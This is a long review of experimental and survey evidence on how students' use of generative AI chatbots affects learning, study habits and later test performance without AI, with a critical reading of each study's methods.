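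Fewer library visits would be weak evidence that chatbots replace other ways of studying, because students had already turned from libraries to Google and Wikipedia years earlier. Libraries had to redefine their purpose as a result (Divekar, 2025).

The survey evidence on reading is thin because neither the Harvard nor the HEPI researchers matched students' answers with library loans, e-textbook views or visits to course websites. Such records would help, but they could also mislead, because a course website logs the same download whether a student reads the chapter or uploads it to a chatbot for a summary. Time spent on each page would be more informative than downloads, especially if the records began before the students had chatbots.

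An experiment at Middlebury College shows more directly how students spend their time. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Everyone received an introductory reading of about five minutes. The researchers randomly chose which students could use AI.

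AI mainly replaced writing in this setting. Students with access to AI reported spending a smaller share of their time on writing, by 5.3 percentage points, and a larger share on reading and searching, by 4.4 points. For a student who used the full 35 minutes, that is about a minute and a half more reading and searching. In the chat logs, 56% of the students with access asked ChatGPT to explain concepts, and 16% asked it to summarise readings.

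However, the students may have counted reading ChatGPT's answers as reading. If so, they could have spent less time on the assigned text. They also had little reason to hurry, because they could not finish the session in under 50 minutes. A student at home with a lot to read and little time has much more to gain from a summary.

In *Can We Delegate Learning to Automation?*, Yang, Shin and colleagues (2024) compared books with chatbots. On three consecutive days, 92 university students in South Korea studied three topics, using books for one, the web for another and ChatGPT for the third. They had 40 minutes per topic, then drew a map of the concepts they had learned and took a nine-question test. They took a second test two weeks later.

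Students put an average of 24 concepts on their concept maps when they used ChatGPT and 19 when they used books. They also did better on the immediate test with ChatGPT or the web than with books. After two weeks, the gap between ChatGPT and books had narrowed, and no single topic showed clear differences.

Yang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT was less effective than books for long-term retention. In their experiment, students forgot less of what they learned from books, but they had scored lower with books at first and did not clearly know more from them in the end. Suppose students score 7 with a chatbot and 5 with a book, and two weeks later score 5 and 4.5. They have forgotten more of what they learned with the chatbot but still know slightly more of it.

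The procedure probably improved the results with ChatGPT. Students had to write down their own questions, highlight what they read, submit answers in their own notes and then review them. This prevented much of the passive use that worries teachers, and it meant students took notes from ChatGPT instead of using it to replace note-taking. That may be why the results with ChatGPT were better here than in the English schools, although the students were also older and ChatGPT was compared with books, not notes.

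### Web search

Web search is the hardest resource to separate from AI. A student who says she "looked it up on Google" may have read only the AI summary at the top, and chatbots now search the web themselves. A student who switches from web search to a chatbot may also stop choosing between pages and combining them herself, because the chatbot can do both for her.

In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbot use interacts with search and browsing in natural settings. They report that chatbot use goes with more individual exploration and a shift in which parts of the web get people's attention. This pattern is more complicated than a fall in browsing, and it concerns general web use, not coursework.

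Students' expectations are weaker evidence. *Towards an AI Buddy for every University Student?* (2026), a survey of 926 students at a Swiss university, suggests that AI study companions may partly replace information-seeking. But the students were judging a hypothetical product, and the suggestion rests on a weak correlation.

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran the largest set of experiments on whether people learn less from chatbots than from web search, with seven experiments and 10,462 participants in total. Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) sets out their theory that people who read a ready-made synthesis may gain shallower knowledge, even if the core facts are the same, because they don't have to find and combine sources themselves.

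*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of the experiments. In the first, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden and then wrote advice for a friend. The second, with 1,979 people, is more revealing because everyone received the same information, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. A third compared Google's ordinary links with its AI summaries for advice on a healthier lifestyle.

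People who learned from AI summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things than people who used web search. The advice they then gave was shorter and less original. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 evaluators who did not know where the advice came from rated the advice based on AI searches as less helpful, informative and trustworthy.

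These outcomes differ from exam performance. The participants judged their own learning and wrote their advice straight after the search, so the results don't show what they would have remembered a week later. Their pay also didn't depend on the quality of the advice, so someone who had read a summary might write only two lines simply because the task felt finished.

A newer experiment found no such disadvantage. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) randomly assigned 194 people to research a familiar debate, such as whether pupils should wear uniforms, using either a search engine or a chatbot. Participants listed arguments on both sides before and after their research. Chatbot users added an average of 2.77 new arguments, and search users added 2.58. Critical reasoning scores were also nearly identical, at 2.82 out of 4 for chatbot users and 2.85 for search users.

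The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. For new arguments, the published averages and margins of error are compatible with anything from a disadvantage of about 0.2 standard deviations for the chatbot to an advantage of almost 0.4. The topics may also have left little to learn, since most adults already know arguments about school uniforms. Chatbot users spent about eight minutes on the task and search users five and a half, so chatbot users gained slightly fewer new arguments per minute. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, by contrast, people who used AI spent less time.

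In a longer study, *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) assigned 40 adults to ChatGPT and 40 to Google and asked them to learn about nutrition for at least ten minutes a day over eight days. The Google users added "-ai" to their searches to remove the AI summaries. On the final test, ChatGPT users averaged 11.6 points and Google users 12.9, a difference of about 0.55 SD.

That would be a large effect if it were reliable, but only 14 ChatGPT users and 21 Google users completed the study. With so few people, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in seven. The people who dropped out may also have differed between the groups.

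Participants' diaries are stronger evidence that the two groups searched differently. Google users described casual browsing in 44% of their entries, compared with 9% for ChatGPT users. They checked information against another source in 19% of entries, compared with 3% for ChatGPT users. ChatGPT also tended to offer finished products. One person who asked how much of each nutrient to eat got a meal plan and then an offer of a grocery list. Several ChatGPT users wanted to see real nutrition labels, and one looked at the packets in the pantry. On a test question that required reading a label, 57% of ChatGPT users were right, compared with 95% of Google users.

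An experiment in China suggests that students may do better with both AI and web search than with either alone. Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, randomly assigned 96 vocational college students to use AI, web search or both, and tracked their eye movements. Students with AI alone finished fastest but paid less attention to sources. Those with both tools scored highest when they applied what they had learned to a similar task, and 78% of them tried to check information across sources.

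They still had both tools during that task, so the result doesn't show what they could do unaided. The researchers had also told every student to verify information. Without that instruction, students with both tools might check much less, as the ChatGPT users in the nutrition study did.

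## Why leaning on AI could weaken learning, and why it might not

How well students do during practice is a poor guide to what they can do later. Psychologists established this long before chatbots, and it is the main reason doing better on homework with AI proves little about learning. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) use "performance" for what a teacher can observe during or just after practice, and "learning" for the lasting change that lets people remember something later and apply it in new situations.

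People can even perform better during practice while learning less. In an experiment by Rohrer and Taylor, which Soderstrom and Bjork review, people learned to calculate the volumes of four kinds of solid. One group finished all the problems on one solid before starting the next, while another did the same problems in mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but the mixed group did better a week later.

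Another experiment in the review is closer to the worry that leaning on AI weakens learning. People learned to follow a moving target with a joystick, and another person physically guided some of them. The guided group did better in training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided group did no better than people who had only watched.

Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, argue that research on chatbots often confuses performance gains with learning. They cite a meta-analysis of 69 studies that set out to measure student learning but reported a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations in "academic performance", which they think probably reflects immediate success at the task. They may well be right, but students who do better work with AI may also have learned more.

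### What students practise when they work alone

Trying to remember something usually strengthens the memory more than reading it again. Roediger and Karpicke had people read short passages. Some then reread the passage, while others recalled as much as they could, without feedback on what they had missed. After five minutes, the rereaders remembered more. After two days and after a week, the people who had practised recall remembered more, even though they had recalled only about 70% of the passage the first time.

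A student who looks up the quadratic formula whenever she needs it gets no practice at recalling it, whether she asks a chatbot or checks a textbook.

Attempts that fail can help too. Soderstrom and Bjork describe experiments in which people saw a word, such as "whale", and guessed which word was paired with it. The experimenters chose partners that almost nobody would guess, such as "mammal" for "whale". People remembered the pairs better after guessing wrong than after reading both words. A student who sees the solution before trying the problem never makes a wrong guess. Still, learning word pairs is much simpler than solving equations, so these experiments are weak evidence for leaving a pupil stuck for 40 minutes. Students who get used to instant help may also become less willing to persist, a possibility researchers have tested separately.

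Putting ideas into one's own words relies on a similar effect. People who complete "hot–???" with "cold" later remember the word better than people who just read the pair. A student who rewrites a lecture does a larger version of this task, because she has to decide what mattered and rebuild the explanation. The English pupils who copied a chatbot's wording into their notes skipped most of this work.

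When students explain something to a classmate, they have to recall it and put it in their own words, and the classmate can interrupt. A student may confidently say that dividing by a negative number flips an inequality, but when her friend asks why, she finds that she knows only the rule. The computing student who forwarded ChatGPT's answers to her classmates gave up this chance to find gaps in her own knowledge. Students can ask a chatbot to play the confused classmate, but they have to think of doing so.

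Without such checks, students are often wrong about how well they are learning. Soderstrom and Bjork cite a survey in which 93% of undergraduates thought studying in one block works better than spreading the work out. Hundreds of experiments have found the reverse. In another survey, 84% of students listed rereading among their study strategies and only 11% listed practising recall. Bjork (1999) warned that learners can be "fooled by their own performance during the training process". A clear explanation from a chatbot could easily mislead students in this way, because they can mistake following an argument for being able to make it themselves.

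People sometimes notice when they understand their work less well. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports an experiment with at most 35 participants, who worked faster with AI tools but were then slower at tasks that required understanding the code, such as finding bugs. The developers were generally aware that they understood AI-generated code less well.

### What good help adds

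Effort helps students learn only if they can use it productively, and beginners often can't. Someone solving an unfamiliar kind of equation has to keep track of the goal, the current line and several possible next steps, which leaves little attention for seeing why a step works. A worked example, a problem set out with its full solution, removes most of that burden.

In early experiments, students who alternated worked examples with problems learned more than students who solved every problem without help. Later studies compared the examples with tutoring software that already gave help during problems. The examples no longer produced more learning, but students who had them learned more efficiently. A general-purpose chatbot that gives a full solution supplies a worked example, so the solution itself need not harm learning. But to learn from it, the student has to study it and then solve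 a similar problem alone, and she can hand in her homework without doing either.

Practice without feedback can also make mistakes habitual. A pupil who believes that (x + 3)² equals x² + 9 may repeat the error in 20 exercises before the teacher returns the work. A chatbot can catch it in the first exercise. In the word-pair experiments, people guessed wrongly and then learned the right answer, so the results support this use of AI as much as they support struggling.

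The third argument for using AI is that students can spend the time it saves on harder material. Yan and colleagues accept that handing over part of a task can free up working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. But they cite a study by Stadler and colleagues that compared students who researched a scientific issue with ChatGPT to students who used a search engine. The ChatGPT users reported less mental effort and then gave weaker arguments about the issue. They apparently didn't use the capacity they had spare for deeper thinking.

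Even the routine practice that AI replaces may be more useful than it seems. In a 1929 experiment by Krueger, some people stopped studying a list of words once they could recall all of it, while others studied for twice as long as they had needed to learn it. The second group remembered more when tested up to four weeks later. A student who lets AI do exercises she can already do may miss practice that would have kept the skill from fading.

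### One equation, three students

Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven call the choice between giving help and withholding it the "assistance dilemma". Students who get too little help get stuck or practise errors, while too much help leaves them with nothing to do. *Assistance dilemma*, a short statement from the learning research centre LearnLab, describes it as "a central battleground of the education wars" between supporters of direct instruction and supporters of discovery. Koedinger and Aleven don't think either side is right in general, and argue that the best amount of help depends on what the lesson is for and how much the student already knows.

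Suppose three pupils have to solve 5(x − 2) = 3x + 8 for homework. The first step is to multiply out the bracket, giving 5x − 10 = 3x + 8. Moving the x terms to one side and the numbers to the other gives 2x = 18, so x = 9.

Dan photographs the question and copies the chatbot's solution. Ruth asks how to start, the chatbot tells her to multiply out the bracket, and she then finishes alone. Imran works through the equation himself but forgets to multiply the 2 by 5, so he writes 5x − 2 = 3x + 8 and gets x = 5. When he asks the chatbot to check his work, it points to the line with the mistake, and he corrects it.

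| | Dan | Ruth | Imran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the first step | no | no | yes |
| Did the algebra | no | yes | yes |
| Found out about a weakness | no | yes, in getting started | yes, in multiplying out brackets |
| Checked the answer unaided | no | no | no |

All three hand in x = 9, so their teacher sees the same performance from each. Imran has practised the most and now knows exactly what he gets wrong. Ruth has practised the algebra but not deciding where to begin, which she will have to do alone in an exam. The hint has helped her learn if she starts the next equation without asking, but if she asks every time, she is only practising how to finish equations that someone else has started.

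Even Imran skipped a useful check. He could have put x = 5 back into the equation and found that the left side comes to 15 and the right side to 23. Pupils can do this in an exam, where there is no chatbot to check their work.

Dan's approach would be the worst for most pupils, but not all. If he had never seen an equation with brackets, he might learn more by studying the full solution and then trying another equation than by guessing for 20 minutes. For a pupil who has solved 50 of these equations, copying one more solution probably does little harm. Some experiments with tutoring software suggest that a moderate amount of help works best, but researchers cannot yet predict the right amount for a particular pupil and problem.

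### Clicks and brain recordings

Fan and colleagues recorded the page views, clicks, mouse movements and keystrokes of the 117 students in their 2023 writing experiment to see whether AI changes how students work. This is better evidence than *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (2025) provides, because that study relied entirely on students' own reports of their engagement. Fan and colleagues gave the students two hours to read and write, then an hour to revise with whatever support their group received. They limited their version of ChatGPT to giving advice, and it was not supposed to write the essay.

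Students who revised with ChatGPT spent less effort on the reading materials than students with no support, but so did students who could chat with a human expert. Only students given checklists designed to prompt self-evaluation evaluated their own work more. Some of what Fan and colleagues call "metacognitive laziness" may therefore be a normal response to having any knowledgeable helper. The clearest difference was in the order of students' actions. Those with the expert moved between revising, rereading and checking the task, while those with ChatGPT mostly went back and forth between the chatbot and the essay.

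The best-known study of this kind, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), added brain recordings. It divided 54 people from Boston-area universities into three groups of 18. One group used ChatGPT, one used a search engine and one used no tools. Participants wrote a 20-minute essay in each of three sessions while a headset recorded electrical activity in their brains. Connectivity, a statistical measure of how closely signals from different parts of the head are linked, was strongest in the group without tools and weakest in the ChatGPT group.

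Kosmyna and colleagues also asked participants to quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. The result from the first session became famous, but the later ones are just as informative:

| Quoted correctly (out of 18) | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| Session 2 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Session 3 | 12 | 16 | 16 |

By the second session, participants knew the question was coming, and most ChatGPT users could answer it. Apparently they could have remembered their essays in the first session too, but hadn't paid enough attention. That inattention still matters for learning, since most homework isn't followed by a quiz. But the improvement suggests that students can change the habit fairly easily.

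The claim that AI use builds up a lasting "cognitive debt" depends on a fourth session, to which only 18 people returned. Nine former ChatGPT users wrote without it, and nine people who had written unaided switched to ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users showed less connectivity than the unaided group had in its third session, but more than it had in its first. The comparison with the first session seems fairer because in both cases people were writing their first unaided essay of the experiment, although the former ChatGPT users had written about their topic before.

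The paper's results section doesn't show lasting harm to the former ChatGPT users' memory either. Seven of the nine quoted their unaided essays correctly, compared with one of the nine who had switched to ChatGPT. But Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, point out that the paper's discussion section gives the two groups' results the other way round.

Stanković and colleagues raise more serious objections. They calculate that a study like this would need about 159 participants. The original researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without clearly explaining how they chose them or corrected for chance findings. Quoting one sentence is also a poor test of learning. The interviewers asked participants to summarise their arguments too, but the paper doesn't report how well they did. The search engine group did as well at quoting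 as the group without tools, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any outside help creates a debt.

Kosmyna's own account is more cautious than many headlines. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* (2025), she explains that more connectivity isn't necessarily better, because it can be a sign of inefficient thinking or overload. She also notes that the experiment cannot show whether habitual chatbot use changes how people think in the long term.

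### Chat logs from Singapore and Germany

*From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness* (Yunus, Gay and Lee, 2025) examined what vocational students in Singapore typed when they revised for real exams with StudyBuddy, a chatbot their lecturers had helped to design. On a software development exam, 103 students with StudyBuddy averaged 68.8%, while two groups without it averaged 51.4% and 68.0%. On an AI ethics exam, the averages were 37.9% with the chatbot and 38.7% without it. The study had no earlier scores for any group, so StudyBuddy may have raised a weak group's software development average by 17 percentage points, or the group may already have been strong and gained nothing from it.

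They also suggest that StudyBuddy made scores on the software exam more reliable, because they report a measurement error of 0.72 marks for students who used it, compared with more than 3.5 marks in the other groups. The figure should be about 3.4 marks by the formula in their paper, so this benefit almost disappears.

In the chat logs, students seem to be avoiding effort. Of 1,674 student messages, 40% contained phrases that Yunus and colleagues treated as signs of dependency, most often "give me" or "answer". About a quarter were extremely short, 82% had no clear connection to the course, and only 1.5% were requests for the chatbot to verify something.

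Good studying could easily look like laziness in these counts. StudyBuddy could set multiple-choice practice questions. A student who typed "give me another question" and then replied "B" would be practising recall, but the first message contains a dependency phrase and the second is a single letter with no obvious link to the course. Researchers would have to read the messages in context to tell studying from laziness.

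*Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026) examined chats in which 98 ninth-grade pupils at three German schools used an AI tutor to prepare for a maths exam. Beforehand, the pupils overwhelmingly chose guided support. During the chats, they wrote almost nothing to suggest they were monitoring or evaluating their own understanding. They scored lower on a test afterwards than on one before, but all of them used the tutor, so the fall could also have come from tiredness or a harder second test.

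The pupils sent only about eight messages each, and they may have noticed their own confusion without typing it.

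## Experiments that test students after the AI is taken away

The German study had no group without AI. In stronger experiments, researchers let a randomly chosen group use AI during practice, then take it away and give everyone the same test. Several teams have done this. In some experiments, the people who had used AI did worse on the test than those who hadn't, and in others they did as well or better.

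### Maths practice in a Turkish high school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, describe an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it took place in autumn 2023 in about fifty ninth- to eleventh-grade classrooms. Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the maths curriculum.

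In each session, pupils reviewed material their teachers had already covered. They first solved practice problems and could use their notes and textbook. One group also had GPT Base, a chat interface much like ChatGPT. A second group instead had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same GPT-4 model but followed instructions, written with teachers' input, to give hints rather than answers. A control group had only the notes and textbook. Everyone then took an exam on the material with no resources.

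| Compared with the control group | Practice problems | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | about the same |

The 17% loss is relative. Contractor and Reyes converted the exam results into standard deviations to compare them with other trials, and put the loss at 0.19 SD. Their conversion implies that the control group earned about 31% of the marks on a hard exam and the GPT Base group about 26%, a difference of about 5 marks in 100.

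GPT Tutor prevented that loss. Pupils who used it scored more than twice as high in practice as the control group, who worked from a textbook, but no higher in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought GPT Tutor was a great success. KQED's headline, *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, is true only of the pupils who used GPT Base.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that pupils often asked GPT Base for solutions and copied them, and did not think they had learned less as a result. Pupils with GPT Tutor more often asked for help or tried an answer themselves. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* adds that even high achievers who used AI were too optimistic about their learning.

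The experiment doesn't isolate copying, the obvious explanation for the loss. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) point out in *AI Meets the Classroom* that, unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor withheld solutions, and that it made fewer errors. Some pupils with GPT Base may have done badly because they learned a wrong method from it.

### Giving up after ten minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three newer experiments, each lasting about 15 minutes, with a total of 1,222 American adults recruited online. The researchers gave the chatbot the correct solutions in advance, so wrong answers can't explain the losses they found.

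In the first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems, starting with ones like 5/6 − 1/3 and ending with ones like (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar and could get a solution by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. The control group did all 15 problems without AI. Both groups saw the correct solution after a wrong answer and could skip any problem.

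The second experiment repeated this with some improvements, and the third used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admissions test. On the final three problems, the results were:

| Experiment | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Effect on solving | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | −0.45 SD | 20% | 11% |
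| 2. Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | −0.20 SD | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 76% | 89% | −0.42 SD | 8% | 1% |

The first result is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that check by copying its answers. The rule excluded 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so more of the weakest people stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, they tested everyone on easy fractions before giving anyone the AI, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. On a three-problem test, a 6-point gap is about a fifth of a problem per person.

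Some of the loss seems to have come from people not trying. In all three experiments, the extra skipping in the AI group was about half as large as the gap in solving. If people would otherwise have solved the problems they skipped, not trying accounts for about half the loss. The difference in skipping was clear in the first and third experiments but could have been due to chance in the second.

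Liu and colleagues suggest that using a tool that finishes a problem in seconds changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels like more effort. Participants may also have been annoyed at losing the AI. The control groups in the second and third experiments lost a sidebar too, but theirs contained only solutions they had already seen or general test-taking tips. Nobody's pay depended on getting answers right, and a student who loses a chatbot before a graded exam has more reason to keep trying than someone earning about $3 for 15 minutes.

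In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues also asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly wanted answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group's 77%.

This isn't strong evidence that asking for hints is safe, because people who asked for hints may have differed from people who asked for answers to begin with. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used the AI at all, solved 89% of the problems, well above the control group. They can't have learned fractions from an assistant they ignored, so they were probably better at fractions or more determined from the start. The groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest had only three easy questions and could easily have missed such differences.

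*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, reports that people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. Here too, the difference may reflect who asked for help rather than the effect of the help, because people who found the puzzles hard would have had more reason to ask.

### Programmers learning a new library

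In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 software developers on Trio, which none of them had used before. All of them used Python, a common programming language. Trio is a library, or ready-made code that other programs can use, and it helps a program handle several jobs at once.

The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant running GPT-4o, which could write all the code for both tasks. Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI. They had to explain concepts, work out what code did and find errors, but not write any code.

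Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports average quiz scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the control group. It also gives the difference as 4.15 marks out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The effect is large either way (0.74 SD). The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance. However, everyone in that group completed both tasks, while four developers in the control group did not.

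The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Developers without AI ran into more errors while they worked and had to fix them alone, so they had more practice at finding them.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users they could classify into six styles:

| How the developers used AI | Number | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
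| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 developers in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the control group, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. The lowest scorers spent the longest on the tasks and sent many messages, so effort in conversations with the assistant doesn't explain the gap. They asked it to fix problems instead of asking why the problems had occurred.

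The two developers with the highest average score had AI write the code, then asked questions about the result. But two people are too few to support advice to students. All the developers also chose how to use AI, so the seven who asked only about concepts may have been programmers who would have learned Trio well with or without it.

In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway. In the second, they gave stricter warnings, and about 25% still did. They then changed to a platform where they could check screen recordings. Other online experiments may have the same problem. Liu and colleagues also asked their control groups not to use AI. If some of those participants had their own chatbots open throughout, the control groups' test scores would be too high and the harm from AI would look larger than it was.

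### A gain that lasted a week

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite, and their experiment deserves as much weight as the others. They tested students in person, with two supervisors in each room, and again about a week later. The 211 Middlebury students studied an unfamiliar topic while writing an essay. The AI group could use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) however they liked. The control group had Google instead, and both groups had Wikipedia and the college library's website.

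| Test without AI | Control group | Group with access to AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, 5 questions | 56.3% | 63.0% | +0.27 SD |
| About a week later, 10 new questions | 49.5% | 54.6% | +0.27 SD |

Access to AI raised scores by about a third of a question on the first test and half a question on the second. The gap shrank from 6.7 to 5.1 percentage points, but the two effects are equal in standard deviations (SD) because scores on the second, longer test were less spread out. Both differences are larger than chance would normally produce, though the margins of error put each effect anywhere from almost zero to about 0.5 SD.

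Only about two-thirds of the students with access used the ChatGPT account on their computers. Contractor and Reyes estimate a gain of about 0.4 SD on each test for students who used it because they were allowed to.

In the second session, all the students also wrote a new essay on the same topic without AI. Graders who didn't know which group a student had been in scored the former AI group 0.30 SD higher for writing style and 0.26 SD higher for relevance to the question. They also scored its overall quality 0.20 SD higher, but that difference could be due to chance.

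Supervisors' observations and students' reports suggest that about 17% of the AI group cheated on the first test, compared with about 5% of the control group. The AI group may have cheated more because they still had ChatGPT open. Contractor and Reyes calculate that cheating could account for at most about a third of the gain on that test. Cheating is a much less plausible explanation for the gain a week later, when the questions were new.

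Students in the bottom quarter for SAT scores or college grades gained only about 0.05 SD from access to AI, while those in the third quarter for SAT scores gained 0.40 SD. These subgroups are small, but the results suggest that AI may help the weakest students least. All the students attended a selective college, so even the bottom quarter had probably done fairly well at school.

Contractor and Reyes used the chat logs to separate students who had AI work with them from those who had it do the work. The second group wrote much better essays than the control group in the first session, by 0.54 SD, but that advantage had disappeared a week later. On the knowledge tests, they scored 0.33 SD above the control group at first and 0.19 SD above it a week later. The later difference could be due to chance, and these students chose how to use AI, so they may have differed from the control group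 in other ways. But if handing over the writing had badly damaged their knowledge of the topic, they should have scored below the control group.

The students without AI thought it would have raised their score on the later test by 25 percentage points, about five times the actual effect. Students who had been allowed to use AI guessed 4 points, which was close.

### Smaller trials with ordinary chatbots

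Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 13 other randomised trials. They included only trials that tested students without AI and had a control group without it. Several used specially designed tutors or guided lessons. The trials below gave students a general-purpose chatbot with few or no restrictions:

| Trial | Participants | What they studied | Effect on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
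| Ba and colleagues | 77 medical interns | children's heart disease, for two weeks | −0.07 SD |
| Bassner and colleagues | 275 programming students | a 90-minute Java exercise | −0.01 SD |
| Hou and colleagues | 95 undergraduates | construction engineering | +0.09 SD |
| Lehmann and colleagues, first experiment | 107 students | Python | +0.25 SD |
| Gan and colleagues | 110 medical students | orthopaedics, for a week | +0.40 SD |
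| Lehmann and colleagues, second experiment | 69 students | Python | +0.42 SD |
| Kavadella and colleagues | 77 dental students | radiation biology | +0.52 SD |
| Huang and colleagues | 187 dental students | practical dental skills, for a week | +0.67 SD |

None of these trials found a substantial loss. Contractor and Reyes combined 26 results from 14 studies, including four results from their own experiment, and put the average effect at +0.18 SD. Some students count more than once because some studies contributed several results. The average covers only students, so it leaves out Liu and colleagues' online adults and Shen and Tamkin's developers.

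Small trials often exaggerate effects, since researchers are more likely to publish a striking result than a dull one. The comparison groups also differ. Huang and colleagues compared students who had both ChatGPT and instructional videos with students who had only the videos. ChatGPT added to what those students were already doing, whereas in the Turkish classrooms it could replace practice.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest why AI might have little effect on average. They treat learning as a combination of how many topics students cover and how well they understand each one. Suppose a student covers four topics in an hour and masters 75% of each. With a chatbot doing some of the exercises, she covers six but masters only 50% of each, so she learns the equivalent of three full topics either way.

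In laboratory experiments by Lehmann and colleagues, students who had the chatbot generate solutions covered more topics but understood each one less well. Students who asked for explanations covered no more topics but understood them better. Neither experiment showed a clear effect overall. The researchers compared these types of use only after seeing the results, so the comparison suggests an explanation but doesn't confirm one. They also found that AI helped students who already knew more about programming and harmed those who knew less, a pattern similar to the uneven gains at Middlebury.

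### Why the results might differ

The type of task may explain much of the disagreement. The Turkish pupils and the adults solving fractions were practising procedures. If a chatbot solves an equation, it does what the pupil must do in the exam. If it writes a paragraph about gene editing, the student misses some writing practice, but she is tested on what gene editing is, and she can learn that by reading the paragraph.

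Some of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation. The developers' quiz tested their understanding of Trio as well as their ability to find errors, and they still did worse with AI. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, doesn't support the explanation either. It found no reliable difference between kinds of task, and the estimated gains were slightly larger for solving problems than acquiring knowledge. It also found no reliable difference by length of study or version of the chatbot. A meta-analysis can miss real differences if the studies it combines are small or measure different things, so these results are evidence against the explanation but don't rule it out.

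Another possibility is that AI does harm when people use it to finish early. The Middlebury students had to stay for at least 50 minutes, and they spent about as long on the learning task with AI as without it. Shen and Tamkin told their developers to work as fast as they could, and Liu and colleagues paid participants the same however quickly they finished. But the Turkish pupils worked in scheduled class sessions and still learned less with GPT Base. Keeping students in a supervised room for a fixed time may help, but it evidently isn't enough to prevent the harm.

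The chatbots differed less than the results did. GPT Base, the fraction assistant, the programming assistant and the ChatGPT used at Middlebury could all give complete answers. People's requests varied more than the chatbots did. At Middlebury, the most common request was for an explanation, while most people in the second fraction experiment asked for answers. The setting may have contributed to this difference. The fraction assistant already had the problem, so a one-word message was enough to get an answer, whereas a Middlebury student who wanted an essay had to describe or paste in the assignment.

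To find out whether styles of use cause the difference, researchers have to assign them at random. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) stresses that participants in the best-known experiments chose their own styles. In a construction-engineering trial, however, Hou and colleagues randomly gave some students a framework for writing prompts. Those students scored 0.86 SD higher than students who had only lecture slides, while students who used AI without the framework scored 0.09 SD higher. The result is promising but needs repeating, because the trial split only 95 students between three groups.

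The delay before a test explains less than one might expect. The experiments that found harm tested people immediately, but Contractor and Reyes found a gain both immediately and a week later. They cite two other trials that retested people after a delay, both with positive results. Kazemitabaar and colleagues ran a ten-session trial with 69 novice programmers aged 10 to 17, and gave a randomly chosen group a code generator. The two groups scored almost the same on an immediate test without AI. A week later the AI group was ahead by 0.41 SD, though the evidence for that gain was marginal. However, Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework did worse on a later test of what they remembered.

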